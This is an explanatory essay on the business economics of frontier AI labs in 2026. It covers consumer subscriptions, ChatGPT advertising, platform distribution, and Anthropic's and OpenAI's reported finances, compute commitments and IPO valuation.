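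The study also found that customers are very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of about −4.6. If that applies to one lab raising its price alone, the lab would lose about 4.6% of its paying customers for each 1% increase. A lab maximising its profit would then keep about 1/4.6 of the price, or 22%, after the cost of serving a customer. On a $20 monthly subscription that is about $4.35, which still has to cover training.

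### Using several assistants

People commonly use more than one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of fairly technical people, 170 active users had tried an average of 2.83 assistants in the past six months. The average is probably lower among the general public. About 20% of ChatGPT's web users also used Gemini in a given week, according to AI Productivity.

Moore's report found that just 13% of people who paid for one AI tool also paid for another, according to 赵's Chinese account of it, *a16z深度报告：AI付费市场，已出现不需要登上大众流量榜的生意*. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services became less common as each service became able to do more.

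A customer may use only one lab's assistant because the assistants do the same things, rather than out of loyalty. Suppose she pays $20 a month for an assistant that writes well and another $20 for one that programs well. If both labs add the missing skill, she needs only one assistant and can choose the cheaper. The labs' combined revenue from her falls from $40 a month to at most $20. Adding features can win a customer from a narrower rival, but when every lab adds the same features, their products become easier to replace. Egan and colleagues' model of demand supports this, since consumers in it differ a lot in how much they want AI but much less in which lab's AI they want.

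The top 1% of payers in the a16z data spend an average of $903 a month and account for 19.5% of all consumer spending on AI, more than the bottom half combined. They mostly buy tools for programming, automation and creative work, often from specialists whose products never appear in rankings of popular apps, so a big free audience is of limited help in reaching them.

### What advertising earns

Most people don't pay for an assistant. In 2025, about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). OpenAI hopes to earn money from the rest by showing them ads.

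OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion of annualised revenue by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October, The Information reports. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that annualised ad revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Retailers advertise more heavily than usual at that time of year, so $2 billion is a safer guide to the business's normal size.

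That is about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, or $1.67 a year (about 3 cents a week) for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Subscribers to the more expensive plans and users in some countries see no ads, so each user who does see them brings in more than that. But ads can cover the cost of serving a free user only if that cost is extremely low. Subscriptions are still much more valuable. If another 1% of users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would gain $2.9 billion a year, almost as much as its ads were earning at the Cyber Monday rate.

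A comparison with Google suggests how much larger the business could become. Fry said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*. Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year. If ChatGPT earned as much per query, it would take in about $50 billion a year, 25 times its rate before the holidays. But the comparison is very rough. Fry counted only questions for which ChatGPT searched the web, and the research firm Graphite has stopped comparing chatbots with search engines because it can no longer do so reliably (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

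Advertisers also need to see results. Days before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion, advertising agencies were complaining that ChatGPT ads weren't working for them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The number of advertisers has grown since then, which suggests that many still think the ads are worth trying, but some may try them once and not come back.

Competition between assistants can reduce ad revenue too. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an assistant that decides, for each question, whether to show an ad or give an ad-free answer that makes the user more likely to subscribe later. For example, if an ad earns 2 cents when the user reads the answer, and 90% of users do, it earns 1.8 cents on average. If leaving the ad out raises the chance of a $150 subscription by one in 10,000, the ad-free answer is worth 1.5 cents, so showing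 the ad is better. But if a stronger rival draws some users away and only 70% read the answer, the ad earns 1.4 cents and is no longer worth showing. An assistant with good free rivals therefore can't show ads as freely as Google could in its search results.

Labs could also earn commissions on shopping. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, charging the sellers a fee. A 2% fee on a $100 purchase is $2, more than an average user brings in from ads in a year. But Moore finds that essentially all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage fees.

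All these projects compete for the same staff and chips. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed work on advertising, shopping and health products so that OpenAI could improve ChatGPT. Sora's closure a few months later also freed chips for other work. OpenAI has kept adding products anyway. According to 赵, it launched tools for office work, images, health, personal finance and job hunting in the six months to October, while Anthropic concentrated on professionals and Google on creative models.

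### Google's existing products

Google already had billions of users to offer its models to. In January 2026 it began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, according to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026). Even an equally capable rival assistant can't find last year's hotel booking in a Gmail account unless the user gives it access. Google's low retention in the card study suggests that these connections hadn't kept people paying by April, although that was only about three months after Google began adding them.

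The main benefit to Google may be that it doesn't need people to pay for Gemini. Its search revenue rose 12% in a year, and the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Advertisers got 8% more clicks and paid 4% more for each (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), which together account for the 12% rise. ChatGPT's growth has evidently not yet hurt Google's search revenue, though growth in clicks is slowing. It was 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months.

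Google's own AI could reduce its search revenue somewhat. AI Mode, which answers a question directly instead of listing links, brings in less money than ordinary search, according to מנדזיצקי (2026), in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*, a Hebrew report on the same results. If a question earns 5 cents in ordinary search and 3 cents in AI Mode, Google loses 2 cents each time a user asks it in AI Mode instead. Google still has good reason to offer AI Mode, because it would lose all 5 cents if the user went to ChatGPT. OpenAI has no search business to protect, so the ads it sells in ChatGPT add revenue without replacing any from search.

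Google's cloud business earns money from AI more directly. Its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Google rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic, so it profits even when customers choose a rival's model. It also designs its own chips, and on the work they do it avoids paying most of Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products.

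But a strong position in one market hasn't always carried over to others. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of business spending on APIs fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Developers choosing a model for their own software don't care what is already installed on their users' phones.

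### Anthropic's own applications

Egan and colleagues cite estimates that Anthropic gets about 20% of its revenue from consumers, compared with 60% for OpenAI at the start of 2026. Anthropic has no advertising business and few casual users to support, so it can concentrate on customers who pay a lot. 7.3% of Claude subscribers have chosen the plan that starts at $100 a month, while only 1.1% of ChatGPT's and 1.3% of Google's have chosen a comparable plan.

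A narrow range of products is also risky. Claude's daily desktop sessions fell in July and August, new subscriptions slowed, and more subscribers left, according to 赵. ChatGPT's growth sped up again in the same period, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. Anthropic has little else to rely on if its customers decide that another lab's model does their work better.

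Anthropic is therefore adding applications too. Besides Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it now sells tools for design, code review and scientific research. Labs have done very well with some applications. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $25 billion on chatbots, and companies other than the labs receive only about $9.5 billion of spending on AI assistants. If "chatbots" and "AI assistants" cover the same products, the labs have more than 60% of that market.

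Labs have found it harder to replace software that already holds a company's records. Older software companies receive 91% of business spending on AI applications for IT departments, 88% for data science and 68% for human resources, and all three shares are rising. But they receive only 4% of spending on AI applications for coding. A human resources department needs its AI to work with records of pay and leave, and the company that stores those records can add an AI assistant more easily than a lab can rebuild the payroll system.

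Each new application also gives some of Anthropic's customers a reason to worry, as Claude Code did for Cursor. A design company that buys Claude through the API now competes with Claude Design, and may prefer to buy from a lab that doesn't compete with it. Google and OpenAI have the same conflict, but Anthropic has more to lose because so much of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use.

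### Meta's advertising

Meta can profit from a model without selling it. Its revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, almost all from advertising. If better AI raised that by 1%, by choosing more relevant ads or keeping people in its apps longer, Meta would gain $2 billion a year. That is as much as ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in before the holidays. Meta would keep the gain even if the price of tokens fell to zero, and cheaper tokens would lower its costs.

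This makes Meta the best protected of the four against falling model prices, but it doesn't make Meta's AI lab profitable. Meta is still poorly equipped to sell Muse Wonder, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of its ad revenue comes from better models. If ad growth slowed, investors might well ask why Meta was paying to train a frontier model when it could use somebody else's. Meta could also lose users' time on social media to assistants. Like OpenAI and xAI, it has launched its own personal agent.

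### Phones, websites and other companies' software

Every assistant depends on companies that control phones, websites or office software. The maker of a phone's operating system, for example, chooses which assistant answers when the user holds down a button. In a survey by PYMNTS (2026), 37% of people who used conversational AI on their phones had used Google Assistant, which PYMNTS attributes to its default placement rather than to any preference for it. But 40% had used ChatGPT, the same share as Gemini, although ChatGPT was rarely the default. Default placement brings in users who don't much care which assistant they use, but the others can still install a different app.

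Direct access to users can be worth more than the model. Court documents showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, about 20 times what Apple now pays Google each year for Gemini. The payments are for different things, and search earned Google a great deal of ad revenue, but Apple, which had direct access to users, had the stronger bargaining position. A US court ruled in September 2025 that Google may not sign exclusive distribution deals for Search or the Gemini app, so OpenAI can compete for these deals. Google may still pay for placement, however, so OpenAI might have to outbid it.

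Messaging apps can shut assistants out more completely. In January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, where more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT by OpenAI's count. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy. Several start-ups now offer personal agents through Apple's iMessage, and Apple could bar them too by changing its terms.

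Websites can block agents, which matters for any lab that hopes to earn commissions on shopping. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the ads that other kettle makers paid for, so Amazon can lose ad revenue even when it makes the sale.

Most sites would lose few visitors by blocking chatbots. Chatbots sent only 0.52% of the visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026, while unpaid search results sent 28 times as many (locaihost_data, 2026, *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI*). Google therefore has more bargaining power over websites than OpenAI does. A small shop may still welcome AI agents, because one that arrives ready to buy is worth far more than an ordinary visitor. The sites most likely to block agents are large retailers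 that customers would visit anyway, and an assistant that can't buy from those retailers is much less useful for shopping.

Software companies can also keep the labs from dealing directly with customers by offering several models. Google's new agent for businesses chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, and Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a business owns the relationship with that business. Anthropic gains sales from Google's agent, but Google can see which jobs Claude does better and move them to Gemini once Gemini does them well enough.

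## What the labs' accounts show

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence so far on whether a lab can make money mainly by selling access to its models. US law required Anthropic to publish them when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, added third-quarter results on November 2, and updated some figures on November 10. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from newspaper reports of what it tells investors.

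### A profit, then a loss

The figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter compute cost and loss are the nine-month totals minus the figures for the later quarters. The results are unaudited.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
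| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 | $1.77 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$1.3 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning more than $2, and it made its first operating profit, which is what remains of revenue after all running costs, including research and staff.

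Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. The $5.0 billion is the whole cost of this compute, not just the extra paid for buying late. But if it had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small profit.

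A company can lose money because it has more customers than its computers can handle, without yet being in a price war. Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute, down from $2.08, but price cuts and discounts of about $600 million explain only about a sixth of that fall. Without them, it would have earned $1.78.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out the donations and the shares it gives to staff. By that measure it made $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, compared with 19% in the second. The donations may not recur on that scale. But paying staff in shares is a regular cost, and shareholders bear it because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

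The net loss looks far worse, at $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104 billion for the nine months. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs, but $21.9 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender can exchange a note for 1% of a company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the lender's claim grows from $1 billion to $9 billion, and the company has to record an $8 billion loss, although it has paid nothing.

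Cash is a better guide here. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of their money.

### Why the gross margin can be 85% or 65%

Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it spends directly on the things it sells, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and about $4.8 billion over nine months. Its gross margin was about 85% in both periods, the number in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

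That calculation leaves out two costs that arguably belong in it. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The other omitted cost is the compute that free users consume. Including both costs lowers the margin to about 65%, which implies they totaled roughly $6.8 billion over the nine months.

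Per $100 of revenue, the two calculations might look like this:

| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Serving paying customers | $15 | $15 |
| Cloud companies' share | Not counted | $13 |
| Compute for free users | Not counted | $7 |
| Gross margin | 85% | 65% |

The split between $13 and $7 is a guess. Only the total of $20 follows from the two margins.

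What Anthropic earns from an extra sale depends on cloud companies' fees but not on the compute used by free users, so neither margin measures it exactly. A cloud company takes a share of every sale it makes. Free users cost the same however many tokens businesses buy, so their compute is more like advertising. In the example, Anthropic would keep about $72 of an extra $100 in sales. That is still far above what Bertrand's model predicts for sellers of identical goods, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models had already become commodities by the autumn of 2026.

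### How a lab with a high gross margin loses money

Only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending goes on serving paying customers. Most of the rest goes on training and research. This is roughly how the company spent its third-quarter revenue, assuming that the cost of revenue was all compute:

| Third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Compute for paying customers | −$2.4 billion |
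| Other compute | −$7.5 billion |
| Donation matching | −$2.0 billion |
| Staff, cloud companies' share and everything else | −$5.7 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic could have reported a profit of several billion dollars by training less. But most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so the profit probably wouldn't have lasted.

The accounts therefore support part of each side's argument. Anthropic can charge several times what it costs to serve a customer, as people who expect labs to profit by staying ahead would predict. But so far it has had to spend almost everything it earns this way on keeping its position, much as the pessimists warn.

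### What would happen if prices halved

Over nine months, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $4.8 billion, leaving a gross profit of $28.4 billion. If competition had halved its prices and the cost of serving each token had stayed the same, selling the same number of tokens would have brought in $16.6 billion and left a gross profit of $11.8 billion. To earn $28.4 billion at those prices, Anthropic would have had to sell about 2.4 times as many tokens (28.4/11.8).

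In general, the number of tokens sold has to multiply by

(R − C) / (pR − uC)

where R is revenue, C is the cost of revenue, and p and u are the new price and the new cost per token as fractions of the old ones. If prices and unit costs both halve, sales have to double.

| Fall in prices | Unit costs unchanged | Unit costs halve | Unit costs fall by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
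| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 8.1 times | 4.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 90% | Impossible | 31 times | 13 times |

Lower serving costs don't help much after a moderate price cut, because serving is a small part of the current price. Even if serving were free, Anthropic would need to sell 1.7 times as many tokens to make up for halving its prices. But after a 90% cut, Anthropic would lose money on every token if serving costs stayed the same, and selling more would increase the loss.

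If prices halved, Anthropic would have to sell 2.4 times as much to keep the same gross profit, and customers might not buy that much. They would do so only if the price elasticity of demand were about 1.27, and economists who studied OpenRouter and Azure found short-run elasticities just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving prices would raise sales 2.1-fold and reduce Anthropic's gross profit by 11%. But if unit costs also halved, gross profit would rise by 7%. Better algorithms alone have been cutting the cost of a given ability about threefold a year, so falling prices would not necessarily hurt Anthropic, as long as it used those savings to lower its serving costs and not to run models that reason for longer.

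Starting from the 65% margin and using the split in the earlier example, Anthropic would need about 2.5 times as many sales after halving its prices, almost the same as before. It would need 4.3 times as many if the whole $35 of costs per $100 of revenue stayed the same for each token. But a cloud company's share falls along with the price, and the cost of free users doesn't rise with paid sales.

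Keeping gross profit steady would not be enough, however, because Anthropic has already promised to spend much more on compute than it does now.

### The $895 billion of commitments

By November 2 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra gives the amounts due by three dates, which work out like this:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
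|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The November 10 update raised the total to $900.9 billion and hardly changed the schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese account of the filing, reports that about $213.8 billion, or 24%, of this total depends on conditions that the parties have yet to meet or comes with a right to cancel first. Some suppliers still have to raise money, finish their buildings or get permits. These conditions could spare Anthropic some payments if the AI market weakened, but they could also leave it short of compute in a strong market. Anthropic warns that tighter credit might delay capacity or make it more expensive.

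Other contracts are much firmer. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It pays only as the three companies deliver that capacity, so a late data centre at least delays the payments.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June. Even if they made all of those purchases within a year, the revenue would cover only a fifth of Anthropic's compute bill for that year. Anthropic offers lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, so it is giving up some margin to make its revenue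 more certain.

So far, customers who were free to leave have mostly bought more. According to Sacra, customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. That growth came in the year agents became useful, and it can't continue at this rate for long. A customer that raised its spending from $100,000 to $900,000 would have to spend $8.1 million the next year to keep pace.

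Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimates that customers who broke its terms or usage policy provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or about $2 billion. Shutting them all out, for instance to stop distillation, would cost it more than three times what it lost to price cuts in the third quarter.

### How much Anthropic has to grow

Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute. To keep that share while paying $116 billion a year for compute, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 48% a year, it would reach $200 billion a year in spring 2029, the middle of the period. It grew by almost 48%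 in the third quarter.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's revenue is still growing quickly. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, well above the third quarter's $68 billion, but Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens that month. The fourth-quarter accounts will be much better evidence than either, because Sacra's figure is an estimate and Ramp's data leave out many of Anthropic's largest customers.

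Anthropic's costs, excluding compute and donations, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. If the pessimists are right and revenue stays at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion in the year to September 2027, when compute would add $70 billion in costs. After that, with compute at $116 billion a year, it would lose about $71 billion a year. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised up to $81 billion more. That money would last until about the middle of 2030.

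Anthropic could do somewhat better than this by cancelling conditional contracts or renting out its spare chips. But if its customers had stopped buying more, other labs' customers probably would have too, and spare chips would be cheap. Labs with idle chips would also have good reason to sell tokens for little more than the cost of electricity. The commitments that now protect Anthropic from a shortage could then help cause the price war that the commodity view predicts.

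Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short (EconoTimes). But Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then. Its purchase commitments alone grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the third quarter, according to Deutscher. The prospectus also warns that the company may never achieve lasting profits, but young companies routinely include such warnings, so the size and timing of the contracts are more informative.

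### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's finances are much weaker. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of shares for staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

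| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| As a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners. When a customer spends a dollar on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group. Anthropic's revenue includes the share that cloud companies keep, but a 65% gross margin implies that this share is no more than about a fifth of the total. Without it, Anthropic would still have taken in at least $13.5 billion.

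OpenAI's costs rose by about $4.1 billion and its revenue by $3.3 billion, so its loss grew in dollars even as it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. If revenue kept growing by 49% a quarter and costs by 24%, OpenAI would break even in about a year, with revenue of almost $50 billion a quarter. If revenue growth slowed to the rate of cost growth, OpenAI would never break even.

OpenAI also has a bigger share of users who pay nothing, and it cut prices sharply in the autumn to win business customers. Its business revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up about half of the total. The growth may be worth the cost if those customers stay, but the accounts don't yet show whether OpenAI is making a profitable investment in them or selling at a loss.

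Investors have become less generous. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. 吕 reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Raising $20 billion would cover less than six months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, although some of those losses may not involve cash.

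### Google can afford to lose money

Google can go a long time without making a profit on Gemini. Its cloud business made an operating profit of about $11 billion in the third quarter (36% of its $30.7 billion revenue), enough to cover OpenAI's adjusted loss for the quarter. Its search business is twice the size of its cloud business. Google doesn't report what Gemini itself earns or costs, so its accounts don't show that selling models is profitable.

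The labs' accounts are better evidence that Google could survive a price war. If Gemini's prices fell to cost, Google would still have its revenue from search and from renting out computers, while Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their income. Google might not want such a war, however, because it gains when Anthropic and OpenAI can pay their bills. It owns shares in Anthropic and expects to collect at least $121.3 billion from it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that Google has also made big sales of its chips to OpenAI.

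### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, for about $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, valuing the company at almost $1.8 trillion. In May, investors had bought shares at a valuation of $965 billion. The sale price was above the planned range, but in late October Tully had reported expectations of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which were higher than the valuation at the sale.

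At $1.5 trillion, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth 20 times its yearly profit in ten years. Ignoring dividends and new shares, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion by then and earn about $195 billion a year. The revenue it would need depends on how much of each dollar it keeps:

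| Net margin in ten years | Revenue needed per year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.8 trillion | 28% |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | 40% |
| 4.2%, as airlines earned in 2025 | $4.6 trillion | 53% |

If Anthropic earned a margin like a successful software company's, it could justify its valuation by growing much more slowly than it does today, as long as it kept growing for a decade. With an airline's margin, it would need several times the revenue of any existing company. The valuation therefore makes sense only if Anthropic has a lasting advantage, or if investors expect to sell to someone who believes it does.

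The successful sale is weak evidence that they are right. Investors had the same nine months of accounts as everyone else, and only about 5% of the company's shares were for sale, so the most optimistic buyers could set the price. Telecom shares were also expensive before investors lost about $2 trillion on them. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", partly because nobody yet knows how strong the labs' moats are.
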